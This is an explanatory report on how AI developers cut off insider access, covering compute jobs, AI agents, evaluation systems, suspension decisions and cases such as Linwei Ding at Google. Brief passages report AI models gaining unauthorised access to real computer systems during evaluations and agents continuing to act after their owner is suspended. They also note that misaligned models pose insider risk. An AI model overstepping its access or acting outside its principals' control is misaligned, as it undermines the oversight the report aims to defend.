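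Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July does not define an insider. Anthropic now thinks fixed lists of required controls for future models are too rigid. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

The July policy contains a much stronger standard for insiders, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Under this standard, once AI can automate AI research, malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation also covers contractors and the chief executive. Anthropic will not commit to meeting it if competitors do not. The 2025 definition was narrow and ambiguous, but it gave outsiders something specific to hold the company to.

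### Why algorithmic knowledge is different

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect research secrets, which may be short enough to memorise. A page of pseudocode takes up perhaps 3 kilobytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send in under 3 milliseconds.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", which are techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way to train a model or clean its data. A training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it, and revoking access closes off only the code and documents.

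Their study drew on a workshop with 20 experts and lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. Six are new since RAND's report on weights, including getting them from former employees. The experts thought even the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, could do this. Some former employees may not realise that what they remember is secret.

Stolen knowledge can also be worth more than a stolen model, because a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights only let the thief run and modify one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had learned the method before its publication could have made any language model they trained far more usable. They would still have needed chips, data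 and engineers, so the damage depends heavily on where a departing researcher goes next.

It also depends on how old the knowledge is. Revoking access can't make what someone already knows less useful, but many secrets lose their value over time. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some discoveries give a company an advantage for only a few weeks, while others remain valuable for years.

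Companies can do more before someone leaves than afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise compartmentalisation most, which means dividing research so that few people know all of it. Their proposal starts with informal need-to-know sharing and moves on to formal compartments with their own access lists. At the highest level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This makes work much harder for researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed that strict measures would improve security and be expensive, but they disagreed on whether the measures were worth it.

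Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that when someone leaves, the company promptly revoke their access, recover their devices, confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and remind them of their confidentiality agreement. For stronger protection, a company should be able to destroy a laptop's encryption keys remotely.

An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a restricted project to someone who lacks permission to open its files. When a company removes a researcher from a project, it therefore has to make the assistant check the researcher's current permissions before answering. Permission checks are harder to apply if the company has trained a model on the project's documents, because it can't readily remove what the model learned from them for one user. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose keeping models trained on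 highly sensitive material inside the same security boundary as the material.

### Compute: instructions that outlast the person

Closing an engineer's account stops them giving the cluster new instructions. It may not stop the ones they have already given.

| What the person leaves behind | Why it may keep working | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | The scheduler checked permission when the person submitted it | Hold it |
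| Running job | The program has already started | Stop it, or pause, review and reassign it |
| Service account | It belongs to a program, not a person | Name a new owner and replace its key |
| Shared key | Everyone on the team uses the same one | Replace it in every program |
| Cloud console login | The cloud provider may keep separate accounts and sessions | Remove the login there and look for new accounts |
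| AI agent | It may hold its own tokens | Pause it and cancel the tokens |

Queued jobs are the easiest to deal with, because holding one does little harm and the company can release it later. A job submitted on Friday may not start until chips become free on Sunday, so a suspension on Saturday has to include the queue.

Deciding whether to stop a running job takes more judgement. If the job can read weights and send data outside the company, an administrator should stop it at once. Abruptly stopping a shared training run may waste colleagues' work, so the administrator can instead have it save its state and pause while a colleague reviews the code. The saved state may have been tampered with, so the colleague may have to restart the run from an earlier checkpoint.

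Shared keys are hard to cancel quickly without interrupting the programs that use them. Engineers normally issue a new key, move each program over to it and then cancel the old one. If 40 programs use the key and the team can move five an hour, the old key stays valid for eight hours, and the person who has just left may still have it. In an emergency, the company should cancel the old key first and accept that programs will fail. An up-to-date record of which programs use which keys makes those failures much shorter.

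Someone with enough permission in a cloud console, the control panel for managing rented machines, can often copy a disk image to another customer's account within the same cloud. The copy never crosses the company's own network boundary, so limits on outgoing data there won't slow it down. A company should block sharing with outside accounts by default and check for recent copies whenever it suspends a console administrator.

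On compute, the company should first revoke the power to create credentials, because a person or program that keeps it can replace everything else the company cancels. It should next cut off agents and suspicious running jobs, then shared keys. Queued jobs can wait a few minutes if none is about to start.

### AI agents acting for someone who has gone

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug. Engineers often let agents use the engineers' credentials, and an agent may start other agents. Suppose a company suspends an engineer at 9 a.m. but overlooks one of the engineer's agents, which has instructions to keep improving a data pipeline. At noon the agent is still changing code, and the log records those changes under the engineer's name.

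This is a security problem, and it could also be unfair to the engineer. An investigator might take the noon entries as proof that the engineer had broken back in, when the engineer had done nothing since 9 a.m.

Each agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to the person who started it, and never have more permission than that person currently has. Redell's chains of links, described earlier, work the same way, because cutting one link also cuts off everyone beyond it. When the company suspends the engineer, all their agents stop, including agents that other agents started, whereas an agent with an independent service account would keep running.

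Administrators should pause an agent rather than delete it, because its instructions and working notes may be evidence and may also clear the engineer. Whoever takes over the agent should read its instructions before restarting it.

A company should be able to revoke an AI agent's access without suspending the engineer who started it, because the agent can be the problem even when the engineer gave it ordinary instructions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which is about government agencies, argues that an AI model with goals its developers did not intend can pose the same kind of insider risk as a member of staff, and that insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted.

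### The ByteDance intern

The best-known public allegation of insider sabotage on a training cluster comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024 it announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Online reports had claimed the sabotage affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the reports exaggerated and said its commercial services and large language models were not affected.

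ByteDance also informed the intern's university and industry associations. In November 2024 it sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance did not explain in its announcement how the intern had interfered with the training, so the case is weak evidence about which control failed. It does show that a leading developer treated a junior person's access to training as enough to cause serious harm.

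After sabotage of this kind, a company has to review every change the person made to shared code, data and settings, and decide which checkpoints it still trusts. Suppose, for illustration, that someone began corrupting a run on 8,000 chips ten days before the company noticed. Going back to the last clean checkpoint discards 1.92 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $3.8 million, not counting the delay.

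This review needs clean checkpoints as well as the protected logs described earlier, so the company should keep older checkpoints for longer than it normally takes to discover a problem. That conflicts with the advice to keep few copies of the weights, but the company can store a handful of older checkpoints offline, under separate keys, without leaving hundreds on the cluster.

### Evaluation systems: hidden tests and unguarded models

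Evaluation systems hold both dangerous models and the records of what those models did. The company has to close access to the models quickly while preserving the records.

Live access to unguarded models should end first, because someone could be misusing it at that moment. In the data-labelling case described earlier, The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the contractors' improper access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. But the route had been open for several weeks. If that means three weeks, the response took about 0.3% of the total time. A faster response would have barely shortened the exposure, but an alert when the key first reached an unassigned model could have prevented most of it.

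A company that has two versions of a model with different levels of filtering could move someone from the less restricted version to the more restricted one while it looks into a minor concern. That person could carry on with most of their work. For example, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters.

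Permission to edit graders and logs should end next, because if someone alters the only copy of a log, nobody can reconstruct the original. Permission to read hidden test questions can end after that, since the evaluator has probably seen them already.

Hidden test questions are useful only while developers have not seen them and the model has not been trained on them. If a departing evaluator passes them on, they may end up in training data, and a later model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. The company should check which questions the evaluator opened and keep a reserve that few people have seen.

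It can then test for a leak. Suppose the evaluator opened 200 of 1,000 questions, and a later model gets 80% of those right but only 70% of the other 800. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 3.3 percentage points:

**√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 800) ≈ 0.033**

A gap of 10 points is about three times that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the 200 questions may have been easier. To check, the company can give both sets to an older model that finished training before the evaluator saw them. If the older model shows the same gap, the company has little reason to suspect a leak. If it doesn't, the company should retire the 200 questions, though it still won't know who leaked them.

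### Finishing a test when its evaluator is gone

Developers publish a good deal about what their evaluations measure, but very little about who takes over when an evaluator loses access halfway through, or how they deal with orphaned jobs and agents. The procedure here is therefore a proposal based on ordinary record-keeping and statistics, not a description of any company's practice.

Every test that could cause harm needs a deputy who can stop it. Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had given them internet access. Suspending the only person who knows how to shut down such a test may create a bigger danger than the one the company was trying to remove.

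The deputy should first decide whether the test is safe to continue. If it isn't, they should isolate the environment and preserve its contents. If it is, they should save a fixed record of the test as it stood when the evaluator left:

- the exact model version, its settings and the tools it could use
- the test questions and the grader's code
- every output and score so far, including failed attempts
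- the planned length of the test and the rules for excluding results
- the evaluator's notes on anything unusual

The system should compute a cryptographic hash of each file and store the hashes separately. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes protect the company if the evaluator has tampered with the test, and they protect the evaluator if someone else later changes the results and blames them.

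An automated test with fixed rules can usually run to its planned end under the deputy. But someone might stop it early because the results so far are convenient, or extend it because they aren't. The company should follow the original plan or, if it can't, decide how to change it before looking at any more scores.

Tests that depend on a person's skill are harder to hand over. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, and a new tester may miss weaknesses that the previous one was about to find. If the first tester found six weaknesses in five days and the second finds none in the next five, the model has not necessarily become safer. The company should report the two periods separately. If the first tester is only suspended, the company can also ask them for a written account of unfinished lines of attack without restoring their access.

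An independent colleague should then check the earlier results. If somebody has falsified 2% of 2,000 scores, regrading 150 at random gives about a 95% chance of including at least one false score, while regrading 50 gives only about 64%. Regrading saved answers can expose altered scores but not altered answers. To catch those, the colleague has to compare the answers with a protected log or run some questions again. A model may answer differently the second time, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

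Whoever decides whether to release the model should know that the evaluator changed midway, what the colleague checked and which results remain in doubt. If the doubtful results could change the decision, the company should repeat the test, even if that delays the release. Otherwise, suspending an evaluator could remove an unwelcome result as effectively as tampering with the test would.

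## Deciding when to suspend or revoke access

A company that can cut off an engineer's or evaluator's access within minutes still has to decide when to do it. It usually decides on incomplete evidence, because copying files for a competitor and moving them to a new laptop can leave very similar log entries.

### Triggers and responses

A company can respond to a warning sign in four ways. It can question the person and leave their access unchanged. It can remove only the permissions they could use to do lasting damage, such as permission to read raw weights or create credentials. It can suspend all their access, preferably while keeping them on full pay. Or it can revoke their access.

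| Trigger | Possible innocent explanation | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | A better job | Review past transfers and narrow access to what the handover needs |
| Transfer to another team | Routine | Remove the old role's permissions on the day of the move |
| Unusual downloads | A new laptop or a deadline | Save the logs, block bulk transfers, then ask |
| Undisclosed outside work | A side project the person forgot to report | Ask for a written account, and narrow access if the work competes |
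| A colleague's report | A misunderstanding or a grudge | Check it against the logs before approaching anyone |
| A government warning | Mistaken identity or old information | Narrow access and ask what the government can share |

A company can restrict someone's access when they resign or transfer, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. If it does this for everyone who resigns, nobody has to take it as an accusation.

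Questioning someone warns them, even though it seems like the mildest response. If they are stealing, they may speed up or delete evidence. The company should therefore save and search the logs first, even if it expects an innocent explanation.

Vetting at hiring can't replace these triggers. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders became a threat only after joining. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises AI developers to track security violations and the number of people with each level of access, alongside vetting. It recommends giving regulators this information confidentially, because publishing it could help a malicious insider. A similar compromise suits triggers. Staff should know that large transfers and outside jobs prompt a review, but don't need to know how many gigabytes count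 as large.

### When insiders steal

The best-known research on timing comes from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insider threats since 2001. By 2011 it had collected more than 550 cases of insider crime, including more than 80 thefts of intellectual property. For one study, its researchers analysed 48 such thefts in detail and modelled how they developed.

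Many of the thieves took material within 30 days of leaving. Silicon UK quoted CERT's Dawn Cappelli as saying that most steal within 30 days of resigning. They usually take things they have worked on themselves, using authorised access, at work and during normal hours. Channel Insider's *IP Thieves An Insider Job* similarly reports that more than half of thieves act within a month of leaving and that 75% take material they had permission to access.

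The general pattern is more reliable than the exact window, because some sources count from the resignation and others from the last day of work, which may be weeks apart. The security firm Cyderes says CERT's window covers 60 days, 30 of them after the person has left, when revoking access late would matter most.

Still, if each thief stole once, at a random moment in a four-year job, only about 2% of thefts would fall in the last 30 days. Companies look harder at people who are leaving, so they probably catch more of those thefts. But for that 2% to become half of the thefts caught, companies would have to be about 50 times as likely to catch a theft committed in the last month as an earlier one.

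A collection of cases has other limits that matter more for a company's decisions. It contains only people who got caught, so it may miss a patient spy who never resigns. It also has no comparison group of honest employees. CERT can therefore estimate what share of thieves were about to leave, but a manager handling a resignation needs to know how likely a departing employee is to steal, and the two figures can be very different. The early cases also predate frontier AI companies, whose staff can leave with valuable ideas in their heads.

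Thieves don't all follow the same pattern, either. In a book chapter on InformIT, CERT's researchers write that they found one distinct pattern in almost every case of IT sabotage, but had less success finding one for theft. *The prince of insiders* (Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues, 2024) also describes multiple pathways to theft.

Cappelli advised reviewing the previous 30 days of a person's activity when they resign. Training slides from the Software Engineering Institute include a log search for that purpose, which starts when an administrator disables an account. The advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but 30 days is too short for an AI company that keeps longer logs.

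### Why most alarms are false

Suppose five of a company's 5,000 staff are offenders. Its detector flags 90% of offenders and 1% of everyone else.

- Offenders flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Innocent people flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- Chance that a flagged person is an offender: 4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

The detector flags about 54 people, roughly eleven of them innocent for every offender. The ratio is this high despite a 1% false alarm rate because there are a thousand times as many innocent people as offenders.

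Running the detector repeatedly makes this worse. If it runs every month and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 11% of innocent staff, or nearly 570 people, at least once a year. A security team that forgets this may see a colleague with two old alerts as having a history of suspicious behavior.

One way to improve the odds is to run the detector on a group with a higher proportion of offenders, such as people who have resigned. If 500 people resign in a year and three of the five offenders are among them, the detector flags about eight leavers, of whom 35% are offenders. This check misses the two offenders who stay, so it can't be the only one.

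The company can also apply a second test to everyone the detector flags. Suppose this test catches 80% of the remaining offenders and wrongly implicates 5% of the innocent people. That leaves about six people, 59% of whom are offenders. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If a researcher works from abroad for a month, the trip may trigger alerts for both an odd location and odd hours, and treating these as separate evidence would count the trip twice.

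The share of flagged people who are offenders also depends on who counts as an offender. According to BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022), the security firm DTEX found that 12% of leavers take sensitive intellectual property. At that rate, 60 of the 500 leavers would be offenders, as would over 90% of the people the detector flagged. DTEX drew its figure from insider threat investigations, so it may not describe ordinary workplaces. Even if it does, many of those 60 may only be keeping documents they wrote. Before calculating anything, a company should decide whether it is looking for spies or for people who broke a rule about files.

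### How much suspicion justifies a suspension

Let *p* be the probability that the person is an offender, *C* the cost of suspending an innocent person and *L* the loss that suspending an offender prevents. Suspension has an expected benefit of *p* × *L* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

**pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L)**

The threshold for suspension is **p\* = C / (C + L)**. Suppose a week's paid suspension costs $20,000 in salary, delayed work and distress (C), and would prevent a $2 million loss (L) if the person is an offender. The threshold is then about 1%. A flagged person with an 8% chance of being an offender is well above it, even though they are probably innocent.

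The same reasoning doesn't justify dismissing them. A suspended person has already lost access, so dismissal prevents only whatever harm they could still do while suspended. Wrongly dismissing someone also does far more harm than wrongly suspending them for a week. Decision-makers should therefore compare each response with the next mildest one, as in this table of invented figures.

| Response | Extra cost if the person is innocent | Extra loss prevented if they are an offender | Threshold |
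|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | $1,000 | $1.8 million | 0.06% |
| Suspend for a week on full pay | $19,000 | $200,000 | 8.7% |
| Dismiss | $1 million | $100,000 | 91% |

If narrowing someone's access would prevent 90% of the loss, the 8% suspect falls just short of the threshold for suspension, so the company should narrow their access and investigate. But narrowing barely restrains an administrator who can restore their own permissions, so the realistic choice is between suspending them and doing nothing, and the threshold drops back to about 1%.

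A company makes a serious mistake if it counts the full value of its model when deciding whether to dismiss someone, because suspension would already have prevented that loss. With a loss of $100 million and a cost of $1 million, the formula then appears to support firing people on a 1% suspicion.

### What the formula leaves out

Taken literally, the formula can give absurd results. In the example, a random employee has a 0.1% chance of being an offender. If a suspension costs $20,000 and the potential loss exceeds about $20 million, the threshold falls below 0.1%, and by the formula the company should suspend all 5,000 staff. Frontier weights are plausibly worth far more than that. The formula fails because it treats each suspension as a separate event with a fixed cost, whereas suspending many people does damage that suspending one does not.

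The most serious of these harms is probably that colleagues stop reporting concerns. An engineer who notices something odd may say nothing if a report would get a friend suspended. Suppose colleagues' reports would normally expose one offender a year, preventing a $2 million loss, and fear halves the chance of such a report. The expected loss is $1 million a year, as much as the direct cost of wrongly suspending the 50 innocent people in the example. People may also stop admitting mistakes that a company needs to hear about quickly, such as copying a file to the wrong place.

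The company also tends to underestimate *C* because the suspended person bears much of it. Colleagues notice the absence and guess at the reason. This harm can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone with family in China will trigger a rule about travel there far more often than a colleague who holidays in Oregon, even if both are equally honest.

The case for a short suspension on weak evidence still holds, but the company should suspend few people at a time, describe the suspension neutrally and decide each week whether to continue it. An investigation should raise or lower *p* within days. If it doesn't, the company still has only its original suspicion, and another week of suspension does as much harm as the first.

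### Linwei Ding at Google

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Google responded after its engineer Ding took thousands of pages of confidential AI material.

| Date | Event | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account | Missed signal |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding pitches his own start-up to investors in Beijing | Missed signal |
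| 2 December 2023 | Ding, in China, uploads more files to another personal account | Signal, which Google detects |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding tells a Google investigator he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted his copies | Decision to leave his access in place |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns, naming 5 January as his last day | Signal |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, suspends his network access and locks his laptop | Decision and cut-off |
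| 4 January 2024 | Google collects his laptop and phone from his home | Recovery of devices |

Google acted three days after Ding resigned, but three weeks after it first questioned him. His explanation was plausible, and many people who give the same one are probably telling the truth. Google could have tested it without suspending or accusing him by searching his earlier network activity, which is how it found the older uploads on 29 December.

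Suspending Ding on 8 December would have achieved less, because he had finished most of the copying seven months earlier. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned. The files were already in his personal account, so blocking him from Google's network probably wouldn't have prevented the download. An earlier search might have brought in the FBI before it happened.

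CERT's 30-day review would also have missed the main theft. A review of the 30 days before the resignation would have found the uploads of 2 December, which Google already knew about, but not the main uploads, which ended almost eight months before the resignation.

Google's data loss prevention system, which watches for suspicious transfers, had missed those uploads because Ding copied text into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. His reading may not have stood out either, since his job authorised him to see confidential material about Google's data centres, according to the indictment.

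Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that he had never used them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade-secret convictions in place. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according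 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors could not prove that motive even with seized devices and an 11-day trial, so a security team shouldn't expect to establish one in an afternoon. Sending a thousand confidential files to a personal account is a good enough reason to suspend someone, whether or not they meant to help a government or a start-up.

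### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, of secretly recording conversations in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and there is no verdict. The timeline below follows the description of the complaint in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, except for the installation date, which comes from Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

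| Date in 2026 | Alleged event | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks an internal AI tool about conference rooms and the meetings in them | Missed signal |
| 28 September | He hides a recorder behind a television | Missed signal |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find the recorder, and the company installs a camera | Signal, and decision to watch |
| 5 October | The camera films him looking behind the television, and security staff find a second recorder in a bag he left elsewhere | Signal |
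| 9 October | The FBI arrests him | Latest likely cut-off |

*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (The National, 2026) reports that he was arrested on 8 October and that OpenAI says it dismissed him the same day. It isn't publicly clear when the company disabled his accounts, so he may have lost access before his dismissal.

Google had questioned its suspect at once and so warned him. OpenAI watched and said nothing, which was reasonable while it didn't know who had planted the recorder. If 20 people could have planted it, each was only 5% likely to be responsible, and suspending all of them would have alerted the culprit. OpenAI got much better evidence by using a camera for a few days.

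Waiting is safest when the company can contain the threat in the meantime, for example by moving sensitive meetings out of the room. Even then it carries a risk, as the second recorder suggests. Waiting would be a poor choice if the suspect could read raw weights, since a whole model can be copied out over a fast connection in an afternoon. A company that wants to watch such a person should first quietly lower their transfer limits, perhaps giving maintenance as the reason.

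The earliest warning sign in the complaint was the questions to the AI tool. A rule that flagged everyone who asked about a meeting room would produce too many false alarms to investigate, even though these questions look incriminating in hindsight. A better trigger would be questions about meetings the person wasn't invited to, especially repeated ones. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a routine check turned up the recorder.

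Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* reports that OpenAI found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or extracted weights, source code or customer data. If that is right, removing the engineer's access to models would have protected little. The company needed to control who could enter the room, so a suspension has to cover badges as well as accounts.

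The evidence about motive has changed since the arrest. A judge first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge then released him on a $1 million bond. Hindustan Times also reports that prosecutors said at that hearing that they had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial should begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

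### Watching staff closely

Monitoring is needed because CERT found that insiders who steal mostly use their own permissions during normal hours, which firewalls and door guards won't detect. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore and Mundie, 2012) describes a vicious cycle in which organisations don't monitor insiders and so don't detect their suspicious behaviour. Finding nothing can then make monitoring seem unnecessary.

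Google logged file transfers, compared badge scans with the locations of employees' logins, and automatically limited the network access of staff travelling to certain countries, including China. These systems caught some of Ding's uploads but missed nearly a year of copying as it happened. Google later found the rest of the uploads in its stored logs. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge in California while he was in China, and Google discovered this only when investigators watched security footage after cutting off his access.

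Evidence about how monitoring harms staff is weaker. Martin and Mercer warn that many personnel security practices have limited empirical support, and they argue that high trust benefits an organisation well beyond security. Researchers who think security staff read their messages may move discussions to personal phones, which the company can't see, and may stop writing down doubts about a model's safety. These effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them, or how much trust a given kind of monitoring destroys, at a frontier developer.

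This uncertainty is a reason to monitor valuable assets more closely than people. Logging every read of the weights intrudes little on anyone's private life and records the act the company most fears. Reading everyone's chat messages is far more intrusive and produces vaguer evidence, because complaints about management are much more common than theft. A company could let investigators open an individual's messages only after an alert about an asset, with a second person's approval and within the legal limits on monitoring.

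It should also tell staff how the system performs. If security flagged 54 people last year, questioned 20 and suspended two, publishing those totals would reveal nothing useful to a thief. It would also show innocent staff who are asked about their downloads that most people questioned are not suspended.

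## Carrying out a revocation

Once a company decides to withdraw someone's access, several departments have to act in the right order. Human resources (HR) knows when the job ends, the manager knows what the person was working on, security can close the accounts, and legal knows which records the company must keep.

### What the standards require

NIST's catalogue of safeguards covers departures in a control called *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. When someone's employment ends, the organisation must:

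- disable their access within a time that it sets for itself
- cancel their credentials
- hold an exit interview that covers security
- collect property such as hardware tokens, keys and building passes
- keep its own access to the information and systems the person controlled

The last requirement is easy to overlook. If an engineer is the only owner of a code repository, closing the engineer's account can lock the company out of it.

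NIST leaves the deadline blank, so organisations set very different ones. *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, a policy of the Texas university TAMU-CC, allows 72 hours after the last day unless a supervisor or HR asks for something else. That would be far too slow for someone who can read raw weights and could copy a whole model in an afternoon. Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* reproduces an older version of the control, in which NIST called prompt action "particularly essential" for people dismissed for cause.

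CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* recommends a comprehensive termination procedure. The *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends a threat management team that includes several departments. NIST's control doesn't specify which department should do what, so the division of tasks below is a proposal for an AI developer.

| | Planned departure | Transfer | Urgent suspension |
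|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Hands over files, jobs and agents | Old manager ends old permissions, new manager requests new ones | Names a deputy for unfinished work |
| HR | Sets the hour when access ends | Sets the date of the move | Tells the person and stays in contact |
| Security | Cuts access at that hour and tests the result | Removes the old role and tests the result | Cuts access, saves evidence and tests the result |
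| Legal | Decides which records to keep | Checks for restrictions on the new work | Orders the preservation of evidence and checks the notice |

### A planned departure

When an engineer resigns with two weeks' notice, the company has time to prepare. The manager should tell HR the same day. HR should then set an exact hour for access to end and send it to security and legal, because "Friday" could mean noon to one department and midnight to another. The US General Services Administration's procedure, *Termination and Transfer* (2022), includes a process for notifying the agency's insider-threat team about people who leave. An AI company should notify its own team as soon as the engineer resigns, so that the team can review past data transfers while the engineer is still there to explain them.

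During the notice period, the manager reassigns everything the engineer owns, including repositories, scheduled jobs, service accounts and AI agents. This period is also the best chance to find credentials missing from central lists. An engineer leaving on good terms will usually mention a key they created for a demonstration two years ago, but may not remember it if someone calls a month later.

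At the agreed hour, security should disable the directory record, cancel credentials, end sessions and deactivate the badge together. Spreading these steps over several days would give the person time to create new credentials.

Security should disable the account rather than delete it, because deletion may also erase the mailbox and files. Legal decides how long to keep them.

### An urgent suspension

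In an emergency, the company may have minutes to do the same work, and the person may resist. A workable order is:

1. Security lists everything the person can use, including shared passwords, agents, cloud accounts and devices.
2. Security copies the relevant logs to a place the person can't reach, and backs up any important data the person could delete.
3. On one instruction, security ends sessions, cancels credentials, locks laptops remotely and deactivates the badge.
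4. HR tells the person at the same moment, by phone or face to face.
5. Someone who did not make the cuts tests them.
6. Security collects the devices and replaces shared passwords and keys.

If files are already leaving, security should skip to the third step and make the list afterwards.

The company should tell the person by calling their own phone rather than by video call on their work laptop. Locking the laptop would end a video call, so whoever runs the meeting would have a reason to leave it unlocked until the end. The person should still be able to reach HR, see their payslips and send in an explanation, none of which requires access to the company's models.

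Security should preserve evidence with the same care whether it may incriminate the person or clear them. It should record who collected each device and when, copy the disk before anyone examines it, and save the list of the person's permissions exactly as it stood at the cut-off. Investigators can use that list to see what the person could have done, and the company will need it if it restores their access.

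### Testing that access has ended

A completed checklist proves only that somebody ticked the boxes. Suppose an engineer has accounts on 40 systems and staff close each one correctly 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that they close all 40 is:

**0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%**

About a third of departures would leave some access open. If a second person checks every system and catches 90% of the mistakes, the chance of closing all of a leaver's access rises to about 96%. At a company with 500 leavers a year, the second check would cut the number who keep some access from about 165 to about 20.

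The tester should look for access that still works rather than check whether colleagues followed the steps. The tester should list the person's live sessions on each system, try the person's old credentials from outside the company's network, and search for keys the person created. Any later use of those credentials should trigger an alert. Successful logins need an immediate response, while failed ones may only be a phone automatically checking email.

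### Three revocations that failed

None of the best-documented failures happened at an AI developer, but each involved cloud servers or databases much like the ones AI developers use.

| | Opexus | Cisco | NCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ended | 18 February 2025, about 4:50 p.m. | About April 2018 | 16 November 2022 |
| Last reported deletion | 5:52 p.m. the same day | 24 September 2018 | 19 March 2023 |
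| Access outlived the job by at least | 1 hour | About 5 months | 4 months |
| What still worked | One twin's network access | A cloud key | An administrator login |
| Damage | About 96 government databases deleted | 456 virtual machines deleted, costing over $2.4 million | About 180 test servers deleted, costing S$917,832 |
| Missed step | Cutting off both twins together | Cancelling the key | Closing access to a standalone system |

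Opexus, a contractor that hosts records for US government agencies, employed the twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers. Both had gone to prison for hacking-related crimes. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation discovered the convictions during a background check and warned Opexus's chief information security officer. Opexus therefore knew about the convictions before it dismissed the twins.

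Their employer fired brothers Sohaib and Muneeb in one remote meeting on 18 February 2025. According to the January 2026 indictment from the US Department of Justice, Sohaib lost his network connection and Windows account at about 4:50 p.m., and tried and failed to get back in five minutes later. Muneeb still had access and told his brother so. At 4:56 Muneeb locked other users out of a government database and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

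A one-hour deadline measured from the dismissal would barely have helped, because Opexus could have met it by cutting Muneeb off at 5:50, two minutes before the deletions ended. Its security staff needed to disable both accounts before anyone mentioned dismissal, because when a company dismisses two people who are likely to talk to each other, cutting off one warns the other. A list of live connections would have shown at once that Muneeb was still connected.

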